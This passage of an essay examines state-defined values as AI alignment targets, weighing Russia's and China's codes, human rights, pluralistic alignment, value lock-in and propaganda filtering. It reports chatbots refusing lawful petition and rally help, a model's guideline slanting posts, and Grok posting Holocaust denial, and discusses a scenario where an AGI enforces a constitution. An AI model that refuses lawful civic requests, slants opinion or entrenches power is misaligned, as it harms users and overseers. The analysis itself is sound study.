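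Cohen's argument describes a real loss that widely used models could cause. If a chatbot drafts everyone's wedding speeches in the same cheerful international style, local forms may disappear without anyone deciding to give them up. On this argument, people would have a reason to mind even if the new speeches were better on average. Edmund Burke had earlier defended customs in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) on the grounds that they hold the experience of many generations, which a single reformer's reasoning can't replace.

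Cohen's argument gives a state's code only limited support, though. He defended things that have value, and he explicitly excluded injustice as not worth conserving. His argument also applies to anything valuable, whether or not an official has listed it. Russia's dissident literature exists and has value, but someone writing reference answers about patriotism may not think to protect it.

The value of a practice also doesn't give anyone a reason to keep an unwilling person in it. Family matchmaking can survive one daughter's refusal. If it could survive only because daughters were unable to refuse, it would fall under Cohen's exception for injustice. His argument is a good reason to train a model on local customs and have it treat them with respect, but not to train it to enforce them.

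### The dispute over Asian values

Asian governments made much the same case in 1993. Their ministers and representatives met in Bangkok from 29 March to 2 April to prepare for that year's World Conference on Human Rights, and adopted the *Bangkok Declaration* (1993). They accepted that human rights are universal "in nature", but wanted people to consider them in light of national and regional particularities and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. They rejected "the imposition of incompatible values" and the use of human rights as a condition for development aid. They also complained that international human rights mechanisms dealt mainly with one category of rights, and asked for equal emphasis on economic, social and cultural rights.

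The Declaration offers little support for a case against the daughter. The ministers reaffirmed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which requires the "free and full consent" of both spouses. They also said that no violation of human rights can be justified, and committed themselves to ending gender-based violence. Much of their disagreement with the West was about jurisdiction. They gave states the primary responsibility for protecting rights and wanted people to seek remedies mainly through national institutions. This is a fair demand from a state whose courts would protect the daughter, but it leaves her without recourse if they wouldn't.

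The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen answered the wider argument in a lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). He was replying to officials such as a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who had said that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own". Sen denied that any set of values distinguishes all the people of Asia, about 60% of the world's population, from everyone else. Even Singapore, with 2.8 million people at the time, had widely varying traditions despite its official interpretation of Asian values.

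Sen then divided the modern idea of freedom into parts, including the belief that freedom matters for the people who count and the belief that everyone counts. Aristotle defended the first but excluded women and slaves. Kautilya, an Indian minister and political writer of the fourth century BC, similarly valued freedom for the upper classes. The emperor Ashoka, a century later, wanted tolerance for everyone, including the tribal peoples of the forests. Europe and Asia have therefore both long had parts of the modern idea, but the complete idea is fairly new in both.

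He also used Confucius to show that loyalty to the family can conflict with obedience to the state, though officials like to present the two values together. When a governor praised a man who had reported his own father for stealing a sheep, Confucius replied that in his country fathers and sons covered up for each other, and that this was integrity. Putin's decree 809 lists both a strong family and service to the Fatherland, so it has the same problem. If a mother asked a certified Russian model how to keep her son out of the army, the list alone would not determine how the model should answer.

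Sen's most awkward example is the Mughal emperor Akbar, whom he admires for letting people choose their religion in the 1590s, while the Inquisition was active in Europe. Akbar also ordered that a young Hindu woman who left her father's family for a Muslim lover be forcibly returned to them. A model faithful to Akbar would protect her freedom to choose her religion but still force her to return to her family. Someone has to decide which parts of Akbar's legacy the model should follow, and there is no rule in that legacy for choosing among them.

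This difficulty affects Sen as well as his opponents. He selected his examples, and tolerant edicts by emperors reveal little about what most Asians believe today. But he also argues that freedom is important in itself and useful, because people who can criticise a government can force it to respond, and this argument doesn't depend on where the idea of liberty came from. His best-known evidence is that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He also found no general statistical support for the claim, associated with Singapore's former prime minister Lee Kuan Yew, that authoritarian rule produces faster growth.

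Sen replied to the charge that human rights serve Western dominance by arguing that the people whose rights are in dispute are Asians, and that Western guilt cannot reduce their claims. His reply applies equally well to AI, since an American company's ownership of ChatGPT has no bearing on whether a woman in Grozny may refuse a husband. But Sen was defending basic rights, and a chatbot conveys much more than those. It may assume that adults normally live apart from their parents, or recommend a therapist before a relative. Putin's complaint is much stronger against assumptions like these than against the woman's right to refuse.

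### Who speaks for a tradition

Russia took the subject of traditional values to the UN Human Rights Council, which adopted its first resolution on them, *Promoting human rights and fundamental freedoms* (2009), by 26 votes to 15 with six abstentions. A women's rights network objected, in WLUML's *UN: “Traditional values” Resolution adopted at Twelfth session of HRC*, that Russia had declined to define the term. The network feared that governments would use the term to excuse violations against women and sexual minorities.

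A further resolution, *Promoting human rights and fundamental freedoms* (2012), passed by 25 votes to 15 with seven abstentions. Countries outside the West were split. Botswana, Mauritius, Mexico and Costa Rica voted against the resolution, Nigeria abstained, and India and Indonesia voted for it alongside Russia, China and Saudi Arabia.

The resolution includes a concession that helps the daughter. Its supporters agreed that nobody should invoke traditions to justify practices that violate human dignity and international human rights law. The Russian Orthodox Church's *Principle of indissoluble link between human rights and moral values* welcomed the resolution as a recognition of how traditional values support human rights. The sponsors themselves therefore accepted human rights as a limit on tradition, and a developer who applied Russia's ethics code within that limit could cite a Russian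 resolution in support.

Russia presented the 2012 resolution before the Council's experts had finished studying the subject. ISHR, an organisation that follows the Council's work, reports that Norway called for a vote and strongly criticised Russia for not waiting. The experts' *Study of the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee on promoting human rights* (2012) appeared that December. It states that there is no agreed definition of traditional values. It also repeats an earlier UN workshop's warning that the people who benefit most from existing arrangements are the most likely to speak on behalf of tradition, while marginalised people have the most to lose.

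A defender of the state's code can reply that all rules need interpreters, and that an elder or a priest probably knows a community's customs better than a contractor in another country who rates a model's answers. This is a good reason to consult them but a weaker reason to let them decide, since the daughter belongs to the tradition too. The Council's experts note that cultural rights include the right not to take part in a custom and the right to renegotiate it. If a developer learns a tradition only from its official representatives, the model will treat her as an outsider to her own culture.

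The experts also found that human rights work is often more effective when it draws on local tradition. In one of their examples, Islamic scholars meeting in Cairo rejected female genital mutilation as a "deplorable inherited custom". If the daughter's family is Muslim, a model could likewise tell her that many Muslim scholars regard a marriage without the bride's consent as invalid, and help her find a relative or imam who will say so to her parents. This might well help her more than quoting the Universal Declaration. The model would have to know the tradition thoroughly and not take orders from its official guardians.

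### Vague values and security doctrine

Vague terms such as "high moral ideals" make the problem of interpretation worse, because officials and cautious companies decide what they mean. "Dignity" is also vague, but courts have spent decades applying it to particular cases in published judgments that lawyers can criticise and appeal. Russia's AI rules have no comparable record.

Some analysts think this openness serves a purpose. *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security Logic* (Varfolomeeva, 2026) traces the policy to the mass protests in Moscow in December 2011. On her account, Putin concluded that Western values had become a way to destabilise his government. Russia's 2014 Military Doctrine then listed activity that undermines "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions", especially among young people, as a military threat. Russian officers writing in the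 defence ministry's journal in 2023 treated the formation of values as something the armed forces must defend. In 2024 the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, said that GigaChat and ChatGPT had different understandings of good and evil.

These texts show convincingly that Russian officials think of values as a security matter. They are weaker evidence about the AI law. Varfolomeeva wrote in May 2026 about a proposal to restrict foreign models, but parliament passed a law without that restriction. She leaves open whether anyone coordinates these policies centrally. Papyshev and Yarime found that companies shaped the ethics code to avoid regulation, which is also hard to reconcile with a plan run by generals. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* describes Russian models as instruments of the regime's "ontological security", roughly its sense of its own identity, but that organisation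 works in a country at war with Russia.

A security motive would not by itself make the values bad, and democracies also protect elections from foreign interference. But if the state regards shared values as a defence against an enemy, a Russian who wants to revise them looks like the enemy's helper. An official, or a model built to satisfy one, might then treat the daughter's refusal as a foreign idea, although women in her own family may have wanted the same thing for generations. This is a serious defect in an alignment target, because a mistaken target is hard to correct when criticism of it counts as disloyalty.

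### The same pressure on human rights

A rights-based target raises the same questions, starting with whose list of rights a developer should use. The Universal Declaration passed in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions, but much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. A year earlier, the American Anthropological Association had warned that such a declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America. The association later changed its position. Its own declaration on human rights, which the Council's experts quote, supports people's right to realise their capacity for culture so long as they don't diminish the same capacity in others.

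Delegates from outside the West influenced the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and claimed it as their own. Pakistan's delegate quoted the Koran in support of freedom of conscience and religion, and China's said that Chinese thought had influenced Western ideas about rights. India's delegate pointed out that earlier declarations had left out equal rights for men and women. These speeches are evidence that governments with different traditions could endorse one list of rights, though the diplomats spoke for their governments, not for the women and girls in their countries.

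Human rights lists also differ. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights contains a preservation clause that makes it the state's duty to promote and protect "morals and traditional values recognized by the community". A company that promises to respect "human rights" therefore still has to choose which list to follow, and an African government could reasonably ask why the company used a global list instead of the continent's own.

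Rights can also conflict. The daughter has a right to refuse, while her parents have rights to practise their religion and express their disapproval. Human rights law treats some rights, such as freedom from torture, as absolute. States may restrict others if they preserve the essence of the right and satisfy a test of proportionality. Under the test the Council's experts set out for freedom of movement, a restriction must suit its protective purpose, be the least intrusive measure that could achieve it, and be proportionate to the interest it protects.

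The test gives sensible results in this case when applied by analogy to a chatbot. A model that refused to discuss arranged marriage with her parents at all would restrict them far more than her safety requires. It could instead help them write to her about why they like the man, but decline to help them take away her passport. Somebody still has to judge what is proportionate, though. A court hears both sides and publishes its reasons, whereas a model gets one side's account and answers within seconds. The developer makes most of the judgment in advance, when it writes the training examples.

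The deepest objection is that rights themselves encode one culture's social order. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina cite Bylieva and Nordmann's argument that European responsible innovation demands tolerance, or even indifference, towards different ideas of the good life, as if they could all coexist without contradiction. They also cite the philosopher of technology Carl Mitcham, who argues that liberalism, in the name of freedom, imposes a cosmopolitan way of life on people who may want a different modernity.

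This argument has some merit. A woman with a right to refuse can still accept her parents' choice, so the right doesn't abolish arranged marriage, but it does turn a custom that everybody once followed without question into one option among several, which changes what the marriage means. Families who valued the old certainty lose something, and defenders of rights should admit that. But what the parents lose under a rights-based target is a guarantee about somebody else's life, which is a smaller loss than the daughter's loss of control over her own life under the alternative. This preference for the individual is liberal, but that doesn't show that it is wrong.

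### Fair agreement and pluralistic alignment

If no list of values is neutral, a developer can look for a fair way of choosing one, as the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true morality and build it into machines. The aim is to keep anyone from simply imposing their views on everyone else.

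Gabriel considered three ways to find such principles. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people already share for different reasons. His main candidate is human rights. The second is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. The third is social choice, which combines people's actual views by voting or a similar method.

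Someone choosing a chatbot's rules behind a veil of ignorance wouldn't know whether they would turn out to be the daughter, her father or a woman happy with the match. They would probably accept rules requiring the model to explain the daughter's options and respect her family's reasons, and forbidding it to help anyone coerce her. They would have little reason to accept a rule that the model always support the state's view of the family, because they might be the person that rule harms. Voting could produce a different result, because parents might outvote daughters. Choosing between these procedures is therefore a moral decision, and Gabriel's account still requires someone to make it.

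In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop the idea further, arguing that following the user's intentions is an incomplete target because AI systems also affect other people, who are owed a justification. Principles that emerge from a fair process could provide one. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried a small version of such a process in 2023. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. The experiment showed that the method is feasible, at least in a country where participants can criticise the government safely. A Russian panel on patriotism would need the same freedom before its agreement meant much, so a fair procedure already depends on some of the rights in the floor.

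Computer scientists work on a related problem under the name pluralistic alignment, which means building models that serve people with diverse values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that common training methods fit a model to average preferences and so erase legitimate differences between groups. The paper also accepts that other ways of combining feedback could preserve disagreement. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) names three aims that Sorensen and colleagues introduced in 2024:

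- Overton pluralism has the model present the range of reasonable answers. The daughter would see the case for meeting the man as well as ways to refuse.
- Steerable pluralism has it adopt a perspective on request. She could ask how a devout aunt might advise her.
- Distributional pluralism has its answers match the spread of opinion in a community. If 30% of people would tell her to obey, about three in ten such users would get that advice.

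The last of these suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it is a strange way to give advice. It can also reproduce state influence. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that pretrained models already reflect, to some degree, the opinions in their training text. Where a government controls the press, those may largely be opinions it allowed people to print. Overton pluralism works better for advice, but someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a censor could use that power too.

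Technical progress on this is quick. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review from October, lists at least seven methods from 2026 alone. PLURAL shows most clearly what a national target would involve. Agarwal and colleagues took the questions about what people ought to do from a survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries. They used language models to turn the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries into everyday dilemmas, each with a reply that the person would probably prefer and one that they wouldn't. This produced about 500,000 examples. They then trained separate versions of a small Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

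They tested these versions on 900 new dilemmas and compared the results with national scores from a different study of middle managers. Training on PLURAL reduced the gap between model and country by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. In blind comparisons, 176 evaluators from India, Brazil and Japan judged the new models' answers more representative of their country. These comparisons used 36 dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so they show that people can recognise the effect but don't measure how often an ordinary user would notice it.

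A developer can therefore move a model towards a nation's measured values without asking its government what they are. But the evaluators had to say which answer was more typical of their country, not which one they agreed with. An answer can be typical of India even if this daughter and millions of other Indians would reject it. Agarwal and colleagues took care to preserve disagreement within each country in their data, but a single model trained on all of it may still give answers near the middle of those views.

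The same kind of survey can test whether people hold the values that a state's code assigns to them. The sociologists Vladimir Magun and Maksim Rudnev did something close to this for Russia, using the European Social Survey of 2006. They found that, compared with people in most of the other European countries, the average Russian placed more weight on wealth, power and personal success and less on equality, tolerance and care for others. Decree 809, which Putin signed in 2022, lists mercy, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material as traditional Russian values.

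The survey is old, and people can sincerely admire ideals that they don't live by. Still, the result suggests that part of the decree describes what the state would like Russians to value. A government may campaign openly for such ideals, but it has a weaker case for building them into a private adviser on the ground that its users already hold them.

For the daughter, the most defensible target combines several of the five. The human-rights floor rules out helping anyone to force her. Within that limit, the model follows her wishes and treats national law and family custom as information about her situation. Fair procedures are most useful for setting the remaining defaults, such as how readily a model should mention the parents' side when she hasn't asked. A state's code can inform all of this as evidence of what a country's institutions care about, but it is a poor final authority, especially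 where the people it describes cannot safely correct it.

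## Whether such codes can fix present values in place

A mistaken value in a state's code does limited harm if people can notice and correct it. The worry about value lock-in is that models trained to follow the code could make such corrections much harder.

### The argument about permanent institutions

The philosopher William MacAskill made the best-known case for this worry in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. One of his examples, according to *what is lock in*, is the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China. Rival philosophies competed there until the Han emperors favoured Confucianism, which then influenced Chinese government for most of the next two thousand years.

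MacAskill expects AI to make such outcomes last longer. Rulers die and can't fully control what their successors believe, but anyone can copy a computer program exactly and keep it running. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman worked out the details in *AGI and Lock-in*, and MacAskill retells their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In their scenario, one state dominates the world after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The state writes a constitution, trains an AGI to enforce it, and makes all military and police robots obey it. Officials store copies of the AGI's weights in several places and reload the original to check whether later versions have drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

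Finnveden et al. define lock-in as the point when the long-run future of some feature of society, until then uncertain, narrows to far fewer realistic outcomes. The people in power may still be able to change locked-in values but very probably won't, which is why MacAskill now prefers the term "persistent path-dependence".

He also describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who can secure their power for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. This is the part of his argument most relevant to present codes, because it doesn't require AGI at the start. A temporary test of values could still fix those values in place if it helped the people who wrote it keep control of the next test.

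The economist Robin Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change a great deal. He doubts that one power will take over the world in the way MacAskill's argument assumes. He also objects to MacAskill's remedy, a long period of moral reflection protected by institutions that limit competition between value systems. Hanson thinks a central power strong enough to limit that competition might freeze values itself. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, calls it contentious to assume that society is malleable now and will become rigid later.

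The Russian and Chinese codes are a long way from an AGI-enforced constitution. That scenario is a reason to be careful about value clauses in systems that might one day do police or administrative work, but it does little to show whether today's chatbots make people's opinions harder to change.

### A loop between people and models

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a mechanism that could already be at work. In their mathematical model, each person has some noisy evidence about an unknown quantity. An AI learns from everyone's beliefs and reports a summary. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already contains their own views, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their more confident beliefs, and the cycle repeats. The group settles on a false belief if:

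number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief the same weight as one's own. With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough to meet the condition. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a chatbot with a billion users doesn't necessarily meet it.

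The proof is about facts, whereas no measurement can settle a dispute over inheritance or marriage. The model also contains no government. The group gets stuck on whatever opinion its early errors lead to, which could be one that officials dislike. A feedback loop therefore favours official values only if something keeps pulling the AI towards them, as a compulsory test might.

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents' opinions on four subjects, including population decline and US campaign finance, were taken from a Reddit debating forum. In every round the agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and summarised all their opinions. On each subject the agents converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

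Real people might not behave like this. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that the amount of convergence in such simulations differs strongly between language models. Agents played by GPT-4.1 drifted apart even without any discussion. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents told to argue for a perspective drifted towards the model's own biases. Some of the convergence that Qiu and colleagues found could therefore be specific to GPT-4.1-Nano.

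Their third study used about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. The researchers measured the variety in users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model, which may have learned from recent users. They found a downward turn at all three switches, though for one of them the result depended on the measure. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

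Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and admit they don't know what caused the drops. A new version might attract people with different tasks. Variety of subject matter is also only a rough measure of variety of opinion, since people can write about fewer topics while disagreeing about them more. The researchers want randomised experiments, which chatbot companies could run most easily.

### From a code to the next test

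A preservation clause could become entrenched through this loop only if it changed a model, the model changed what people read and write, and their text trained the next model. Officials would then test that model against the old list of values.

Nobody has measured whether an ethics code changes a model's behaviour, but a single sentence of instructions can change it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examined a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to add context to posts. Using X's published instructions, the researchers had Grok explain 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. Of its statements about the posts in favour, 35% were supportive and 10% were opposed. Of those about the posts against, most were supportive and only 4% were opposed. When the researchers removed one guideline, which asked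 for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant.

That guideline doesn't mention abortion. If a company copied a vague phrase about tradition from an ethics code into a system prompt, the phrase could likewise change a model's answers on subjects its drafters never considered. The idea that companies use ethics codes this way is conjecture.

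The evidence that models influence people is better. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics and told them to preserve the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers then simulated a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users in which some used such a tool. In the simulation, the average opinion on abortion moved in the model's direction by up to 8.9 times the size of the original shift, because simulated users read slanted posts, adjusted their views and wrote again.

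The size of this effect depends on how firmly people hold their first opinions. In a simple version of the model, everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced. If people give their first opinion a weight of 30% and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards its own position, the average opinion eventually shifts by about 1.9 times the original nudge. With a weight of 10%, it shifts by about 4.7 times the nudge. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who influences everybody and never changes their mind. A certified model is closer to this neighbour than to the AI in Qiu and colleagues' study, which follows its users' opinions.

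Experiments with real people confirm that chatbots can persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment in which Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as the benefits of rent control. After three rounds, 34% of the control group had abandoned the belief. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade, and they asked about the belief immediately afterwards. It is less clear how years of ordinary use would affect somebody's views on the family.

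Models absorb the text that governments and citizens publish, as the experiments with Chinese state media showed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites studies in which people who wrote with a model produced less varied text and picked up its vocabulary. The next model may train on that text. Developers can try to filter out machine-written pages, but *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that this doesn't remove a model's influence on what people write themselves. The paper calls the long-run consequences "genuinely unknown". The evidence is mostly about style and ideas, so it is still a guess that altered moral values return to models in the same way.

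Repeated official testing is the part of the loop with the least evidence, because Russia's checks are not due to start until March 2027. The draft rules allow the test items to be updated at most once a year but don't require any updates. If the tests work as intended, they would make the loop through training data less necessary. An ordinary model might gradually follow public opinion as it moved away from the values listed in decree 809, but the developer of a certified model would have to bring it back in line with that list each time.

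### An invented example

Suppose that 40% of people in a country favour a reform that would give daughters the same inheritance as sons. The official test leads developers to build a model that presents the reform favourably only a tenth of the time. Each year, public opinion moves a fifth of the way towards the model:

next year's support = this year's support + 0.2 × (10 − this year's support)

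All the figures below are invented percentages. Support falls by 6 points in the first year, a fifth of the 30-point gap, and by less each year after that as the gap closes. If the model mirrors public opinion instead, there is no gap and support stays at 40%.

| Situation | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model stays at 10% | 40 | 34 | 29 | 25 | 13 | 10 |
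| The same, but experience also pulls people a tenth of the way back to 40% each year | 40 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 21 | 20 |
| People divide their use equally between this model and one that mirrors opinion | 40 | 37 | 34 | 32 | 20 | 10 |
| The model mirrors opinion | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A pull of one fifth a year is probably far too strong for most moral questions, and the example leaves out parents, schools, courts and other media. Still, it shows that people's own experience can do more to protect the reform than a competing model can. A competing model that mirrors public opinion only slows the fall in support for the reform, because its own support declines along with the public's.

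The timing of a correction matters too. If officials replaced the model with a mirroring one after three years, support would stay at 25% rather than return to 40%. They could then accurately say that the new model matched public opinion.

### When opinion changes but the rules don't

A model could also protect an existing order without changing anybody's mind. Suppose 60% of people now favour the inheritance reform and the model describes it fairly, but refuses when a woman asks for help drafting a petition, finding volunteers and planning a lawful rally. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused many such requests when the setting was China.

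Support for the reform stays at 60%, but supporters may not know that they are the majority. The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for hiding one's real opinions under social or political pressure. A petition or a rally can show supporters how many others agree. Without one, each may go on believing that few others want the reform, and officials can say that nobody is asking for it. An opinion survey wouldn't detect the model's part in this, because opinion hasn't changed.

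Researchers have measured chatbots' refusals but not how they affect the number of petitions people organise. People organised for centuries without chatbots, and determined campaigners can still write their own leaflets. The effect would be larger if AI agents did most clerical work and officials kept full use of them while their critics didn't. In MacAskill's extreme scenario, the state no longer needs human soldiers and officials, who might refuse to enforce an unpopular rule.

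### Why official values might still change

History offers strong evidence that values are hard to lock in. The Soviet Communist Party controlled newspapers, schools and publishing for about seventy years and promoted atheism for most of that time, yet Russia's present list of values puts the spiritual above the material. MacAskill accepts that societies have changed constantly so far, but compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably and still ends up in one slot. This is a fair reply to the view that change must continue forever, but it doesn't show that change is about to stop. A list of values for chatbots also removes few of the things that have upset regimes in the past, such as wars, economic crises and quarrels over succession.

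People may also distrust an official model. DiGiuseppe and Robison told some participants that ChatGPT had a bias against their political party. The warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and the share who abandoned their belief fell from 34% to 22%. Participants given the strongest warning wrote and argued more. Even so, most of the effect remained. A citizen who supports the government might also not mind a bias in the government's favour.

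Distrust also depends on knowing about the bias. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people saw chatbots as less biased than human sources and resisted their arguments less. A Russian who doubts everything on state television may be less sceptical of an assistant that also helps with recipes. The planned open register of approved models could help by showing which ones have passed the state's test.

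Chatbots can weaken beliefs as well as fix them in place. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a conversation with an AI lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12.5 points compared with a control group, and a single tailored message lowered it by about 10. An official model might even harden its opponents' views. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, found signs that people with more extreme views could become more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them.

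Competition is another protection, since many Russians use foreign models and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open one. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar slants in models from different companies, possibly because the companies train on much of the same web text. The Russian government may also reserve some uses for sovereign and national models, which would leave users no alternative for those uses.

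A code's drafters can amend it, as the changes to the Russian code's English text show. The option to amend protects officials who change their minds more than it protects citizens who disagree with those officials.

### Rights-centred codes and present views

Rights-centred codes can also preserve the views of their time. In the 1950s the European Commission of Human Rights rejected complaints from men whom West Germany had punished for homosexual acts. In 1981 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a similar ban in Northern Ireland violated the right to private life. A gay man consulting a model trained on the earlier decisions would have received the answer, in the language of human rights, that he had no case. The law changed because someone brought a new case anyway and the Court agreed to hear it.

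MacAskill calls the general problem a "lock-in paradox", because people may have to fix some institutions and ideas in place, such as free speech, to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He also suggests that if the United States wins the race to build superintelligence, the American founders could turn out to have fixed liberal values for a very long time. This would be lock-in even if readers who share those values welcome it.

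MacAskill would rather avoid locking in values altogether, but if lock-in is unavoidable, he prefers values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory." Schliesser quotes this passage in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) to illustrate what he calls social and even political obtuseness, which he traces to MacAskill's lack of attention to conscience. Someone at a ministry, or at a company that writes a constitution for its model, would also have to decide which values count as open-minded.

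A rights-centred code has an advantage if it protects the means of revising it. An auditor could test for this by asking a model trained on the code to help organise lawful campaigns to strengthen the code and to weaken it, such as a petition to repeal part of the EU's AI Act. The same test would work for Russia's decree 809 or the US executive order on neutrality. If the model helps only with campaigns to strengthen the code, it is protecting present views, whatever the code contains.

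Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that neither the EU's AI Act nor its Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms, is likely to stop a writing assistant from unintentionally slanting millions of posts.

### Features that keep a code open to revision

The most useful feature is probably a review date after which a value clause lapses unless somebody renews it. Forethought's *better futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. With an expiry date, officials must defend the list in public, rather than critics having to persuade them to reopen it.

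A review also needs evidence from outside the model's influence. In the inheritance example, a survey in the third year would find 25% support and seem to justify a model that rarely favours the reform. Reviewers could compare that result with a survey from before the test began, or with the views of people who seldom use the model. Such comparisons will become harder. *The social consequences of AI delegation* questions whether any group free of AI influence still exists.

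If test items are public, a historian or a religious minority can challenge specific ones. A regulator worried that developers will train their models on the items could keep some secret during the test and publish them afterwards. But publication achieves little if criticising the items is dangerous.

Appeals should go to someone other than the body that made the decision. Users should be able to appeal as well as developers, because the daughter who loses an inheritance argument has a reason to challenge the reference answer itself, while a company whose model has failed is motivated to change the model and move on.

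Having several models helps only if they are independent of one another. Four assistants built on the same Qwen weights could share a slant even if four companies sold them. Different owners, training data and test authors would offer more protection. Models that report experience and evidence from outside the country instead of repeating local opinion would also help, since the competitor that mirrored it in the example only delayed the decline.

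### Filtering state propaganda out of the data

Developers can also try to break the loop by filtering the training data. The Latvian company Tilde did this for TildeOpen, an open model for 34 European languages, partly because it was worried about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators think the network mainly aimed to get into the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers. An audit that *TildeOpen LLM* cites found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Some chatbots may have found the articles by searching the web, which filtering the training data wouldn't prevent.

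The developers first removed websites on lists of known propaganda sources, including sites under EU sanctions, but still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the Russian text. They then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the documents. Blocking websites alone would probably have missed many copies, as it would with Chinese state material.

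But the second filter selects text by topic, whatever opinion it expresses. It could delete both a Russian mother's forum post against the war and an article praising the war, or both a gay Russian's account of his life and an attack on him. The developers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuances, including from forums. A model with this gap would rely more on text in other languages for information about the war, so the views of Russians who disagree with their government could be missing from the model as well as from the press.

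Nobody knows how well the filter worked, because the developers couldn't afford to train a second version without it and didn't test the finished model for political bias. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. A more selective filter would remove only text that matches known state material and keep independent and exile Russian writing on the same subjects. This would take more work, and somebody would still have to decide which sources count as independent.

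## What a model should do when local laws conflict

If a developer keeps exile and independent Russian writing in a model's training data, the model's answers will probably break Russian law. The same model may also serve people in China, Germany and the United States, where other answers are illegal.

Suppose the model receives three requests. A student in Chengdu asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989, when the Chinese army killed hundreds, possibly thousands, of protesters and bystanders. A 20-year-old man in Kazan asks whether a relationship with another man could be normal and happy. A man in Dresden asks for a leaflet arguing that the Nazi gas chambers are a myth.

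Often one country forbids an answer that another merely allows. The US Constitution protects the Dresden leaflet, for example, but doesn't oblige a company to write it, so a company can obey both countries by refusing everywhere. But if it treated every law this way, a student in Toronto would get no answer about the killings of 1989. Refusing everywhere also doesn't work when one country requires what another forbids. Executive order 14319 requires the language models that US agencies buy to prioritise historical accuracy, while a public chatbot in China that described the killings accurately could lose its right to operate. A company that wanted to sell to US agencies and offer a chatbot in China would need two versions of its model.

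### The law on each request

Germany has the clearest rule. Section 130 of its Criminal Code allows up to five years in prison for publicly denying or playing down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace. The section exempts education, research, art and reporting, so a model can explain what deniers claim and why historians reject it. It is less clear whether an answer in a private chat counts as public, but the man in Dresden wants a leaflet to hand out. In November 2025, the Paris prosecutor's office added Holocaust-denying posts by xAI's model Grok to an existing investigation of the social network X.

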